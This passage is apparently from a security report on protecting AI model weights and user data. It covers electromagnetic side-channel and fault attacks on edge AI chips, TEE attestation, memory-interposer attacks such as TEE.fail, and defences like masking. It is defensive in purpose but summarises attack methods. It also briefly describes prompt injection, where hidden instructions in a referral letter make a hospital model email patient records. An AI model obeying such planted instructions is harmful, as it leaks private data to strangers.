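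Not every deployment involves mutual distrust between supplier and customer. The publisher of a free, open model has no secret weights to protect, so only the customer's doubts about the supplier remain. A city that trains a model for its own cameras is both owner and operator, and its main worry is the public. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model is in a similar position, but its adjustments may be confidential even though the original weights are not.

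### What researchers have recovered from edge hardware

Several teams have recovered text, inputs or weights from commercially available AI hardware by measuring the electromagnetic signals its chips give off as they compute.

The text results bear most directly on privacy. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran a small Llama language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. They assumed an attacker who has practised on a similar device and can place a probe next to the processor, but never touches the victim's software. When the model produced one of 50 known words, chosen for their medical or private nature, the attack identified the word 97.2% of the time. The researchers also reconstructed users' prompts from the probe's signal, and the reconstruction contained the prompt's keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests.

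The laboratory conditions made the attack easier. Every prompt told the model to say a greeting and one keyword, so the important word always came at the same point. The researchers fixed the processor's speed and used a timing signal from the device to line up their recordings. They also drew the training and test recordings from the same collection, which leaves open how well the attack would work on a second device.

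Accuracy fell sharply for words that the attack had not been trained on. The right word fragment was among the top 100 guesses, out of about 128,000, in 67% of cases, but almost never among the top five. An attacker with this accuracy could not transcribe a conversation but might still learn its subject, because the version trained on the 50 words gave higher confidence scores for medical terms it had not been trained on than for ordinary words.

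Models other than language models are also targets. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues attacked Google's Coral Edge TPU, a commercial chip for running neural networks, to recover the inputs of the model running on it. They note that edge devices often process medical images and biometric data.

To steal a model, an attacker usually needs to know how its layers are arranged before working out the weights. *TPUXtract* demonstrated this first step on Google's Edge TPU, recovering the layer settings of widely used image models such as MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50.

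The second step has a longer history. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recovered 9,564 parameters from two layers of an image model on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for edge AI. It assumed that the attacker could open the device and place a probe at the chip. Collecting up to 20 million measurements took ten days. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access, which the owner of a street camera cannot do.

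By 2026, the attack had become easier. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image model on the newer Jetson Orin Nano. They needed 100,000 to 300,000 measurements on average, again with a probe at the chip, and they also had to choose the model's inputs. A security claim that gives a number of measurements should therefore also give a date, because a better analysis method can recover more from the same number of measurements.

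*Kraken* also reports picking up weight-related signals from a desktop graphics card one metre away, through glass. Two million measurements narrowed the candidates for a single weight from 5,106 to a handful, but only on the assumption that the seven weights before it were already known. The paper describes exploiting this leakage as not yet practical, so distance from the machine still protects the weights for now.

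None of these attacks recovered a complete trained model, and the best evidence suggests that doing so would be difficult. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on both *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*, simulated an attacker with noise-free measurements. The attacker recovered an eight-layer image model after 5,000 measurements and an 11-layer model after 20,000, but had not recovered a 21-layer model after 200,000, by which point computing had cost more than $5,000.

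The attack is difficult because the data passing through a trained model becomes less varied in the deeper layers, which gives the attacker less to compare, and because rounding makes different candidate weights produce identical results. Earlier experiments, including *BarraCUDA*, partly avoided the first problem by using models with random weights.

Qaiss and colleagues then added noise at the level they estimated for *BarraCUDA*'s equipment. With more than 12 million measurements, the simulated attack recovered 33.9% of the weights in a trained model's first layer and 1.74% of those in the second. These results make it seem unlikely that an attacker could extract a full large language model through emissions.

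We can be less confident that small edge models resist copying. The simulations used floating-point numbers, whereas many edge devices store weights as integers to save memory, as the *Kraken* target did. Qaiss and colleagues say integer models may be easier to attack but leave the question open. An attacker can also settle for an approximate copy, which took far fewer measurements than an exact one.

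Other attackers may want to break a model rather than copy it. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) removed the case from a USB device that runs image models and fired single electromagnetic pulses at the chip from close range. At the most sensitive spots, 18–31% of pulses reduced the model's accuracy to below 5%, and it stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model. The device kept returning answers without any error message.

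Pulses could do this even while the device was idle with a model loaded. A check that runs only at loading time would miss the damage, as would the checksum comparison in the AICM's MDS-08 if it covered only the stored file. Kučerák and colleagues suggest having the device periodically classify a test image with a known answer and reload the model if the answer is wrong.

The team tested only one unit and did not run an equally long series without pulses for comparison. The attack was also crude, since the attacker could not choose which wrong answer resulted. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) describes more ambitious aims for fault attacks, including causing a specific misclassification or planting a backdoor after deployment. It adds that someone who only wants to stop a device can usually do so more simply, such as by cutting its power.

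### How one captured device can endanger a fleet

A successful attack on one camera matters more if thousands of others run the same model. Oesch and colleagues explain that an attacker with a stolen copy of the model can use it to develop an adversarial example, an input altered to make the model fail, and then use that input against every device in the fleet. A captured device's firmware and communication protocols can also help the attacker attack the others.

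The figures in this example are invented. A fleet of 10,000 devices shares one model, and extracting it from a single device costs an attacker $50,000. Each device the attacker can then exploit is worth $100. If one extraction lets the attacker exploit the whole fleet, the attacker gains $1,000,000, for a profit of $950,000. If it lets the attacker exploit only the captured device, the attacker gains $100, for a net loss of $49,900.

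The attack breaks even at 500 devices, or 5% of the fleet. The owner can make it unprofitable, without making extraction impossible, by ensuring that one extraction compromises fewer than 500 devices. Giving each device its own keys helps, but an adversarial example can still work on every copy of the same model. Varying the models may not solve this problem, because even separately trained models often share weaknesses.

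The calculation changes if later extractions cost less than the first. Suppose that $45,000 of the $50,000 pays for equipment and for learning how the chip behaves, and each device then costs $5,000 to open. Giving each device its own keys still deters the attacker, because nobody would spend $5,000 to gain $100. But if the attacker finds a software flaw that opens each further device for $10, the same $45,000 investment yields a profit of $855,000 across the fleet, despite the separate keys.

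Attackers may not need laboratory work to compromise many devices. Oesch and colleagues recount how hackers in 2021 gained access to 150,000 live cameras made by Verkada, which had neglected basic measures such as unique, complex passwords and proper network controls. The hackers also obtained audio recordings, physical addresses and customers' Wi-Fi credentials. For most fleets, fixing shared passwords should come before shielding chips against electromagnetic probes.

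The illustration also assumes that the attacker profits from each device separately. A competitor who wants the model itself needs only one copy, however well the owner has separated the devices. Even part of the model can be useful. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, an attacker who kept the recovered early layers and retrained the rest needed less training data to match the original's accuracy. Adversarial examples made with that partial copy also worked better against the original than those made with a model trained from scratch.

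### Which threats shrink

Some attacks depend on sharing a machine with strangers. Alhalawani and colleagues cite one that recovered up to 40% of English text from a language model by watching activity in a processor cache, a small, fast memory that the attacker and the victim shared. A hospital with its own server has no outside tenants, but malware on the server or a user in another department could try the same attack.

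Network eavesdropping also becomes harder. An attack called Whisper Leak infers the topic of a conversation with a hosted model from the size and timing of encrypted messages. If the model and its user are on the same offline device, there is no network traffic to observe. If the model runs on an on-premise server, messages still cross the building's network, so an attacker must first gain access to that network.

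An organisation that runs its own model usually knows who its users are. It does not face millions of anonymous accounts, and outsiders cannot copy the model by sending it large numbers of queries. The organisation loses this protection if someone connects the model server to the internet without proper access controls. It also loses it if someone steals a camera that runs the model, because no provider limits how often the thief can query it.

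An air gap removes an attacker's live connection to the model. To get in, they have to hide something in a file or equipment that staff will carry inside, or recruit someone who already has access. They need similar means to get stolen data out. Some attacks, however, don't need to send anything out. For example, hidden instructions in a document can change the model's answers once the document is imported in a routine batch of records.

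## How can weights and data be protected on a server someone else controls?

Encrypting the model files on a hospital's server does not stop an administrator from taking the decryption key or copying the weights from memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent both by running the whole workload inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The model's vendor releases the key only after verifying what the machine is running. A hospital can use the same method to protect patient records on a server that a contractor runs.

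### Releasing a key to an approved machine

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the roles in this exchange. Their document, RFC 9334, comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It defines a vocabulary and not a protocol, so two products that both follow it may still be incompatible. In the hospital example, the roles are:

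- The attester is the hospital's server, which produces signed evidence about itself.
- The verifier checks that evidence against a policy and issues a result.
- The relying party is the vendor's key server, which uses the result to decide whether to release the key.
- The endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence.
- The reference value provider supplies the approved values for comparison.

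One organisation can fill several roles. The vendor would probably run both the verifier and the key server, and supply the reference values for its own software. The release then goes as follows:

1. The server measures its software as it starts, a process called measured boot. Code in read-only memory calculates a hash of the bootloader (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes) before running it. The bootloader does the same for the operating system's kernel, and the chain can continue up to the program that runs the model.
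2. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. Protected hardware signs the nonce together with the measurements, so an administrator cannot pass off last month's evidence as new. The evidence also includes a public key that the TEE has just generated.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurements with the reference values. It also checks that the firmware is recent enough and that the manufacturer has not revoked the machine's signing key.
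4. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the model's decryption key with the TEE's public key and sends it. Administrators who intercept the message cannot use it.
5. The TEE recovers the key and decrypts the weights in its own memory. The copy on disk stays encrypted.
6. The permission expires after a set time, and the server has to produce fresh evidence to renew it. Microsoft describes this as a renewable lease, because the state of a system can change after the first check.

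The software inside the TEE has to enforce the expiry by erasing the key and the weights, so the server must measure that software too.

An incomplete list of measurements can undermine attestation. When a virtual machine starts, its host supplies configuration tables (ACPI tables) that can contain small programs. In an attack called BadAML, a malicious host could use these programs to read and alter the virtual machine's private memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an analysis by a developer at a company building a TEE-based blockchain network, Intel's firmware can measure these tables, but Google Cloud publishes no signed reference values for them. A verifier that ignored the tables would approve a machine even if its host had supplied a malicious table.

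### Why the GPU needs its own evidence

A large language model runs mostly on a GPU, with its weights in the GPU's memory. Oesch and colleagues point out that measuring only the processor reveals nothing about the attached accelerator. A TEE on the processor also cannot protect weights once they leave it over an exposed connection. According to Microsoft, the vendor must also trust the GPU drivers and hardware that reads memory without going through the processor.

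Birkholz and colleagues call a machine with several separately attested parts a composite device. One part, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and adds evidence about how they fit together. On an AI server, the TEE on the processor can take this role. It checks the GPU's evidence, sets up an encrypted link and only then sends the weights across. A model spread over several GPUs also needs protection on the links between them.

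The verifier must confirm that the GPU's evidence comes from the GPU in the server being checked. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) forged the processor's evidence, then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Their GPU workloads passed the check while running without TEE protection. One of the applications they broke this way was a front end for a language model.

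Hardware makers are trying to bring the GPU inside the protected boundary. Intel (2026) advertises TDX Connect as end-to-end protection for AI workloads, and AMD's SEV-TIO specification has a similar purpose. A buyer should still ask which GPU models, drivers and links are protected in the specific server being offered.

Slalom, an older research design, does not need a trusted GPU. A small TEE sends heavy calculations to an ordinary accelerator and checks the results. Slalom can keep the inputs private, but it exposes the weights to the accelerator. It could therefore suit a hospital that wants to protect records while using an open model, but not a vendor that wants to protect a proprietary model.

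### What attestation does not prove

Successful attestation shows that hardware with a recognised signing key reported approved measurements. The approved software may still have flaws, and the model's provenance needs separate evidence.

Attestation also does not show that the model behaves safely. A hidden instruction in a referral letter could cause the hospital's model to email a patient's history to a stranger. If the model has permission to send email, every measurement would stay the same and the lease would renew as usual. Microsoft likewise says that confidential computing in general protects assets from the host but does not constrain what a manipulated model does through interfaces it is allowed to use.

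Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may store measurements from startup and sign them much later, when it receives a nonce. A signature made this morning could therefore cover measurements of software that the server loaded three weeks ago. Those measurements might not reveal an attacker who has since taken over the running program. A verifier can require more recent measurements or regular restarts, but both add work, and restarts interrupt the service.

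The evidence also provides little information about where the machine is. The developer's analysis separates confidential execution, attestation and custody. Custody covers who physically controls the hardware and whether they protect it from tampering. Chip manufacturers supply confidential execution and attestation. Cloud providers protect the hardware with guards and locked doors at their data centres, so custody was easy to overlook until researchers built cheap equipment to attack the hardware directly.

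### Running the hardware and verifier on site

Confidential computing does not require a public cloud. Intel's server processors offer SGX, which protects individual programs, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. AMD's counterpart to TDX is SEV-SNP. Chuang and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 EPYC machines. Intel also sells the newer Xeon 6. According to the developer's analysis, the hosting companies OVH and OpenMetal offer TDX on bare-metal servers, which the customer controls directly. Nvidia's confidential H100 GPU first shipped in 2023, according to Unmitigated Risk, a security engineer's website.

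On its own server, the hospital becomes what Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* calls the infrastructure provider. Its staff have to turn on the protection, keep the firmware current and set up the services that attestation needs. In return, the chain of trust is shorter, because a bare-metal server has no intermediary layer like the one Microsoft runs on Azure. There, TDX measures Microsoft's layer, and a separate mechanism measures the customer's operating system. According to the developer's analysis, a customer cannot confirm that the running layer matches the source code Microsoft has published.

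Confidential computing slows a model mainly when data moves between the processor and the GPU, because one has to encrypt the data and the other has to decrypt it. Weights cross once, when the model loads, and prompts and answers are small. A language model that stays loaded should therefore slow down less than one that repeatedly swaps weights in and out. An organisation should measure the slowdown with its own model, at the load it expects in its busiest hour. Olympio and colleagues found that waits rise steeply near full capacity, so even a small slowdown matters there.

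Someone also has to run the verifier. If the hospital is protecting its own records from a contractor, it can run the verifier and the key server on one machine, which Birkholz and colleagues allow. A vendor protecting weights from the hospital would not accept this, because the hospital could approve a machine that leaks the weights. At a connected site, the vendor can run the verifier remotely. An air-gapped site needs a verifier and key server inside the building, so the hospital has physical possession of them too.

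The vendor could protect the on-site key server by requiring the server itself to pass attestation before receiving any keys. The vendor could also keep the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. Either way, the hospital should be able to see the verifier's policy. Otherwise the vendor could change an approved value and stop a working clinical system without explanation.

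A verifier can check a signature offline, but it needs current information to judge what the signature means. For Intel hardware, the company's developer guide lists certificates for the machines' signing keys, revocation lists and data on acceptable firmware versions. A site can keep its appraisal policies on a local caching server or supply them directly to the verifier. Staff at an air-gapped hospital could download the other information on a connected computer and carry it in with the weekly threat updates. The site should set an age limit for this information, because a verifier using an old revocation list could approve a machine whose key the manufacturer revoked after the list was issued.

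The vendor has to supply new reference values with every approved software release, because the verifier will reject a healthy server if they arrive after the software. For AMD hardware, *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites an open-source tool that calculates a virtual machine's expected measurement in advance, so the hospital can check the vendor's value independently. The IETF is also drafting CoRIM, a common format for reference values and endorsements, according to *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

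GPU evidence needs the same treatment as processor evidence, and buyers can easily miss that verifying it may depend on the manufacturer's online services. A simple acceptance test is to disconnect the site from the internet, restart the server, and check whether it can still verify both the processor and the GPU and load the model. The test should run for longer than one renewal period, because a cached result can hide the dependency for days.

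### Three cheap attacks on server memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. WireTap and TEE.fail read the encrypted data passing through. Battering RAM also redirects memory accesses from one location to another.

| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | What the attacker gained |
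|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4, an older generation of server memory | Under $1,000 | A key for signing attestation evidence |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, in the case Intel responded to | Under €50 | Reading and writing of protected memory, which can expose attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine |

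All three attacks need physical access to the server. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the Battering RAM team works, says that attack needs limited access to the motherboard. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, because the researchers could watch only one memory channel and had to steer the data they wanted onto it. According to the developer's analysis, WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15.

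TEE.fail works because Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker can match repeated patterns to known values without breaking the encryption. Chuang and colleagues call this a step back from earlier SGX processors for personal computers. Intel made the change to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, which is too small to hold a large language model.

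The earlier estimate for the cost of a memory interposer was around $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. This still takes some skill, but a vendor can no longer assume that only a well-funded laboratory would try.

Extracting an attestation key is worse than reading one server's memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's key from a machine with the highest trust status, then used it to sign evidence for workloads that had no TEE protection. A vendor that releases weights to any genuine, up-to-date Intel machine could therefore send them to an impostor even if all its customers guard their servers well, because the attacker only needs to open one suitable server somewhere.

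Intel and AMD both treat these attacks as outside the scope of their products' protections. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption provides limited confidentiality and no integrity or anti-replay protection against physical attackers. It therefore did not plan to assign a CVE, the public identifier that many vulnerability scanners rely on, so an auditor's scan may miss the weakness. Intel (2025) kept the same position after TEE.fail. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigation.

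Customers had some reason to expect more protection, because Intel had said in an earlier paper that TDX strengthened defences against limited physical attacks on memory, including some active ones. The two statements may both be true, since TDX could protect against a few physical attacks and exclude others, but a buyer could easily have missed the distinction.

Intel recommends a partial fix for Battering RAM, a memory mode that adds cryptographic integrity checks and is available on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. These checks can detect the redirected memory accesses, but they offer no obvious help against TEE.fail, which only has to read data. Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that a microcode update, which changes a processor's built-in instructions, cannot replace the encryption on existing chips. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract for a talk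 on the Battering RAM work, reports that the attack also defeats firmware defences that manufacturers introduced after an earlier memory attack.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack, requiring no interposer, that extracts the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited weak access controls around the fuses that store the secret. The chip derives its signing keys from that secret, including keys for different firmware versions. Anyone who has the secret can therefore sign false evidence that old firmware is current. For this reason, a verifier's policy should be able to reject a whole processor generation as well as outdated firmware.

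### Guarding a server that can be opened

An attacker who wants to use an interposer in a large cloud provider's data centre has to get past the guards, install the equipment and retrieve the results. At a hospital, the server may share a room with network switches, and a maintenance contractor may work there alone for an afternoon. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which the hospital's administrators have.

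Limiting releases to known machines prevents an impostor elsewhere from using a stolen attestation key under another machine's identity. Birkholz and colleagues write that the verifier can list individual devices, or the owner can run an endorser that vouches only for the owner's devices. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing lists of approved processors and location checks.

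Intel is developing a standard version of the ownership check. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) describe a signed statement that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, another Intel employee, Benny_Intel, announced a first tool for extracting the identities these statements need. According to the developer's analysis, resetting a platform gives it a new identity, which invalidates endorsements of the old one. The developer found no announced equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

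These statements can show a vendor that a server belongs to the hospital. They cannot show that nobody at the hospital has opened it, so the hospital still needs physical controls:

- Staff keep the server in its own locked cabinet, and nobody, including a repair engineer, opens it alone.
- At delivery, two people compare the memory slots with reference photographs and apply numbered seals, since someone could add an interposer before the server arrives.
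- A case sensor and a camera record every opening, and their records go to a system that the server's administrators cannot edit.
- After an unexplained shutdown, someone inspects the memory before the key server releases another key. Fitting an interposer normally means removing a memory module, which requires turning the server off.

These measures protect a vendor against thieves and contractors much better than against the hospital itself. A hospital that wanted to steal the model could inspect its own server and report no problems. The vendor could ask for independent inspections or put the server in a neutral hosting facility. If the hospital refuses both, the vendor has to include the risk of theft in its price or supply a model whose theft it could tolerate.

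Confidential computing is useful even though it still depends on locks. Dionna Glaze, who worked on it at Google, argued in a quote included in the developer's analysis that it makes forcing a provider to disclose customers' data "technically too expensive", and that no security layer is perfect. Her argument applies fairly well to a hospital. Without a TEE, an administrator could copy the weights from a desk in a few minutes. With a TEE and up-to-date firmware, the same administrator would probably have to enter a monitored room, shut down the server and fit custom equipment. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't make a valuable model safe in an unguarded back office.

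### Choosing the length of a lease

The lease limits how long a server can keep using a key after the vendor withdraws its approval. The vendor can send a connected server a message to stop immediately, but an attacker can block that message, so the vendor has to rely on the lease. A healthy server that loses its connection can also use the key only until the lease expires.

With a 72-hour lease, a server that loses its approval just after renewing can run for up to 72 more hours. A healthy server that renews just before a five-day outage runs for three days and stops for the last two. If it last renewed a day earlier, it stops for the last three days. The downtime is the outage length minus the time left on the lease, or zero if the lease outlasts the outage.

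| Lease | Longest run after revocation | Downtime in a five-day outage, renewed just before it | Downtime if renewed 24 hours before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
| 72 hours | 72 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| 120 hours | 120 hours | None | 24 hours |
| 168 hours | 168 hours | None | None |

Renewing the lease more often keeps more time on it. That helps a healthy server keep running through an outage, but it gives a revoked server the same extra time, so the trade-off remains.

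The figures assume that the server stays on. If the key exists only in the TEE's memory, a power cut erases it, and the key must be released again before the server can run the model. A storm that cuts both power and the internet could therefore stop the model on the first day, even if the lease is still valid. Backup power reduces this risk, and a key server on site removes the need for an outside connection.

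The TEE also needs a reliable way to tell when the lease has ended. Birkholz and colleagues warn that many TEEs have access only to a clock outside the protected area. An administrator could set that clock back and keep the model running. The software can use a processor counter that the host cannot alter, if the hardware has one. It could also limit the number of answers per lease, which requires no clock but works only if every restart needs a new key release.

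At an air-gapped site with its own verifier, servers renew their leases locally, but revocations arrive by courier. If the courier comes once a week, a revocation that just misses one trip waits seven days for the next. A server that renewed its 72-hour lease moments before the revocation arrived could then run for another three days, or ten in total. Cutting the lease to 24 hours would reduce the total to eight days. Sending the courier twice a week instead would reduce it to about six and a half.

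All these periods start when the vendor issues the revocation. If it takes ten days to notice a compromised server, a 72-hour lease allows up to 13 days of use. If an attacker has already copied the decrypted weights, the lease has no effect on the copy.

The vendor will probably want a short lease to reduce the risk of theft, while the hospital will probably want a long one to reduce the risk of downtime. They could agree on 72 hours with an emergency extension. During an outage, a hospital manager would phone the vendor, and two of the vendor's staff would approve a signed code that extends one named server's lease by 48 hours. That would cover the five-day outage without permanently lengthening every server's lease, but the server's software would have to accept the code offline and reject any attempt to reuse it.

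## What can protect a model on a device that may be captured?

The owner of a street camera can encrypt the model's weights and release the key only to approved software, as on a server. However, the camera may have too little protected memory for the model and no computing power to spare, and a thief can spend months attacking it. The owner therefore has to combine partial protections and plan for one of them to fail.

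### Why small devices cannot copy the server solution

Most edge devices that have a TEE use Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for the operating system and apps and a secure world for small, sensitive programs. *DarkneTZ* (2020), an early system for protecting models with TrustZone, put the secure world's memory at around 16 MiB, enough for about 16.8 million one-byte weights with no room left for calculations. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 GB even at half a byte per weight, roughly 200 times as much. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), phones still reserve only megabytes for TrustZone.

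The secure world is also slow, because the device's GPU is usually outside it. *TEE-X* (2026) runs parts of large vision models on the CPU inside TrustZone, since using the GPU could expose the weights. Kang and colleagues (2026) report that running an entire model inside a TEE can take up to 50 times as long as running it on a GPU. In that worst case, a camera that normally analyses 25 frames a second would analyse one every two seconds.

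Very small devices can support even fewer protections. Sen and Dasgupta point out that many microcontrollers lack full TEE support and that heavy security calculations drain batteries. TrustZone-M, a version of TrustZone for low-cost chips, helps only if the manufacturer configures it well. *SMARM+* (2026) cites practical attacks that exploited misconfiguration and weak key storage. Some protection is still possible. *Verifiable and confidential DNN inference on low-end edge devices* (2026) reports a working prototype that runs on a microcontroller board and uses little memory.

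Long service lives make mistakes harder to correct. A hospital can replace a server with a vulnerable processor, but a city that has just installed 10,000 cameras will probably keep them for years, often with old firmware, while attacks on their chips get cheaper.

### Running part of the model in a TEE

If a whole model does not fit in the secure world, its owner can protect some of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation, by running them there. DarkneTZ does this. According to Oesch and colleagues, it reduces the risk of membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether someone's data was in the training set. The layers outside the secure world remain exposed.

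In *Benchmarking the Overhead of Running Neural Networks in OP-TEE*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the TEE itself added little overhead, but splitting a model by layers slowed it significantly and saved little memory.

A more serious weakness arises when a company fine-tunes a public pre-trained model on its own data instead of training one from scratch, as companies often do. The exposed layers can then closely resemble a model that anyone can download. Oesch and colleagues report a finding from work on TEESlice, a later system, that an attacker can exploit the public model, which undermines the assumptions behind earlier partitions. For example, if a company fine-tunes a public ten-layer model and hides the last two layers, a thief could copy the eight exposed layers, take the other two from the public model and retrain the result with a modest amount of data.

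TEESlice therefore separates the public and private parts before training. The public part can run on the GPU because it holds no secrets, and the company's own data affects only the parts inside the TEE. In large models, the private part often consists of adapters, small sets of weights added during fine-tuning. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that keeping every adapter in the TEE causes excessive delays as data moves in and out. Its framework shields only the adapters that would help a thief most.

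Other designs protect even less. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI on mobile devices, describes TSQP, which keeps the scaling factors of an 8-bit model in the TEE and runs most of the arithmetic outside it. A buyer considering such a design should ask whether its developers tested it against an attacker who has the public model from which the protected one was derived.

Slalom, which uses an untrusted accelerator, hides the model's inputs instead. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the TEE adds a random R to an input X and sends X + R to the GPU. The GPU multiplies this by the weights W and returns (X + R)W. The TEE then subtracts RW, which it calculated in advance, to get XW. With X = 3, W = 5 and R = 7, the GPU receives 10 and returns 50, and the TEE subtracts 35 to get 15. In practice, X, W and R are large tables of numbers. The TEE can check the GPU's result with Freivalds' algorithm,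 a randomised test that is faster than repeating the multiplication. The weights remain exposed because the GPU still receives W.

Researchers have more recently tried to bring the whole model and its accelerator inside the protected boundary. TZ-LLM (Wang et al., 2026) borrows ordinary memory for the secure world when a language model needs it. Claiming that memory, then loading and decrypting the weights, can delay the first word fragment of output by 11.6 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B. To shorten the wait, TZ-LLM decrypts layers as the model runs. It also puts a minimal driver for the phone's AI accelerator in the secure world, according to *LLMs in Cloud*.

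Software support can be just as big an obstacle. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes onnx2c, a tool that converts models from the widely used ONNX format into simple C code for microcontrollers. It supports only about half of the format's operations, so a team may have to choose a model that the tool can convert.

A TEE that resists malware may still fail against someone holding the device. TrustZone controls which software can read an area of memory but does not by itself encrypt that memory. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) describes accelerator designs that encrypt external memory and check it for tampering. They include each block's address and a version number in the encryption, so the same data looks different each time the chip writes it. This avoids the repeated patterns that TEE.fail exploited on servers, but the chip still gives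 off signals as it computes.

### Making the chip's signals less useful

Masking splits each secret value into random shares. A weight of 23 could become 200 and 79, which add up to 279, or 23 on a counter that returns to zero at 256. The next time, it could become 5 and 18. Measuring one share therefore reveals nothing about the weight. A second technique, hiding, makes the timing or power use of operations less predictable. Oesch and colleagues stress that both must cover every step that handles secret values, including memory transfers.

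Oesch and colleagues cite an area-delay overhead of 4.7 to 5.4 times for masked neural networks. This figure multiplies the circuit's size by the time it takes, so a fivefold overhead could mean a circuit that is twice as large and takes two and a half times as long. A manufacturer might accept that for a small model in an expensive product, but it would be hard to justify in a cheap camera.

Shuffling is a lower-overhead form of hiding. The device performs its calculations in a random order, which makes recordings harder to compare. However, researchers have recovered the order from side-channel measurements, in the BlackJack attack and in later work. The scheduler and the random-number generator therefore need as much protection as the weights.

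Manufacturers can build such countermeasures into an FPGA, a chip whose circuits they can configure after production. Some FPGAs also detect tampering and erase their keys, but an attacker could deliberately trigger this response to shut down a device such as a heart monitor. Oesch and colleagues also warn that encrypting the chip's configuration does not protect weights that the chip loads from external memory.

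A company that buys off-the-shelf chips cannot add masking circuits. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a way to train a model so that it can run with some protection on an unmodified Google Edge TPU. Each layer is trained in several versions, and the device picks one at random for each inference. The loss function, the score that training tries to minimise, has a term that pushes the versions' weights apart in addition to the usual one for accuracy. Each training step uses a random combination of versions, so that any version of one layer works with any version of the next.

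The Edge TPU cannot follow an instruction such as "if the number is 2, use version 2". It has to multiply the chosen version by one and the others by zero, then add the results. For convolutional layers, which are common in image models, it runs every version and keeps only one result. Model size and running time therefore grow with the number of versions.

The team looked for leaks by comparing measurements for one fixed input with measurements for random inputs. By convention, a statistical score above 4.5 means the two sets are distinguishable. With highly varied versions, the score fell below 4.5 for most of a network, and accuracy changed by less than 1%.

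The defence adds variation but leaves the average signal unchanged, so a layer that scores below 4.5 can still have a signal that an attacker could detect with more measurements. The score grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so a layer that scores 4 would score about 8 with four times as many. Three versions of each of 20 layers give about 3.5 billion possible models, but that number can overstate the protection. The versions are interchangeable, so an attacker who recovers any one version of each layer has a working copy.

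### Reshuffling the weights

Oesch and colleagues discuss a way to change a model's weights without retraining it or changing its answers. Take a layer that computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), followed by one that computes z = Vh + c. Here x is the input, W and V are weights, b and c are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The device can reorder the neurons with a permutation matrix P and multiply each by a positive number, using a diagonal matrix D:

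W′ = DPW, b′ = DPb, V′ = VPᵀD⁻¹

The new output weights V′ undo both changes. The table shows an example with two neurons and two inputs, x₁ and x₂.

| | Original | Reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron, h₁ | ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1) | ReLU(6x₁ − 2x₂ − 4) |
| Second neuron, h₂ | ReLU(3x₁ − x₂ − 2) | ReLU(4x₁ + 8x₂ + 4) |
| Output, z | 8h₁ + 6h₂ − 1 | 3h₁ + 2h₂ − 1 |
| Result for input (2, 1) | h = (5, 3); z = 40 + 18 − 1 = 57 | h = (6, 20); z = 18 + 40 − 1 = 57 |
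| Result for input (0, 1) | h = (3, 0); z = 24 + 0 − 1 = 23 | h = (0, 12); z = 0 + 24 − 1 = 23 |

The neurons have swapped places. The one now first is twice as large as before, so its output weight shrinks from 6 to 3. The one now second is four times as large, so its output weight shrinks from 8 to 2.

The second input shows why the multipliers must be positive. The old second neuron has the value −3 before ReLU, and ReLU changes it to zero. Doubling −3 gives −6, which ReLU also changes to zero. Multiplying −3 by −2 would give 6, which would pass through ReLU and change the answer.

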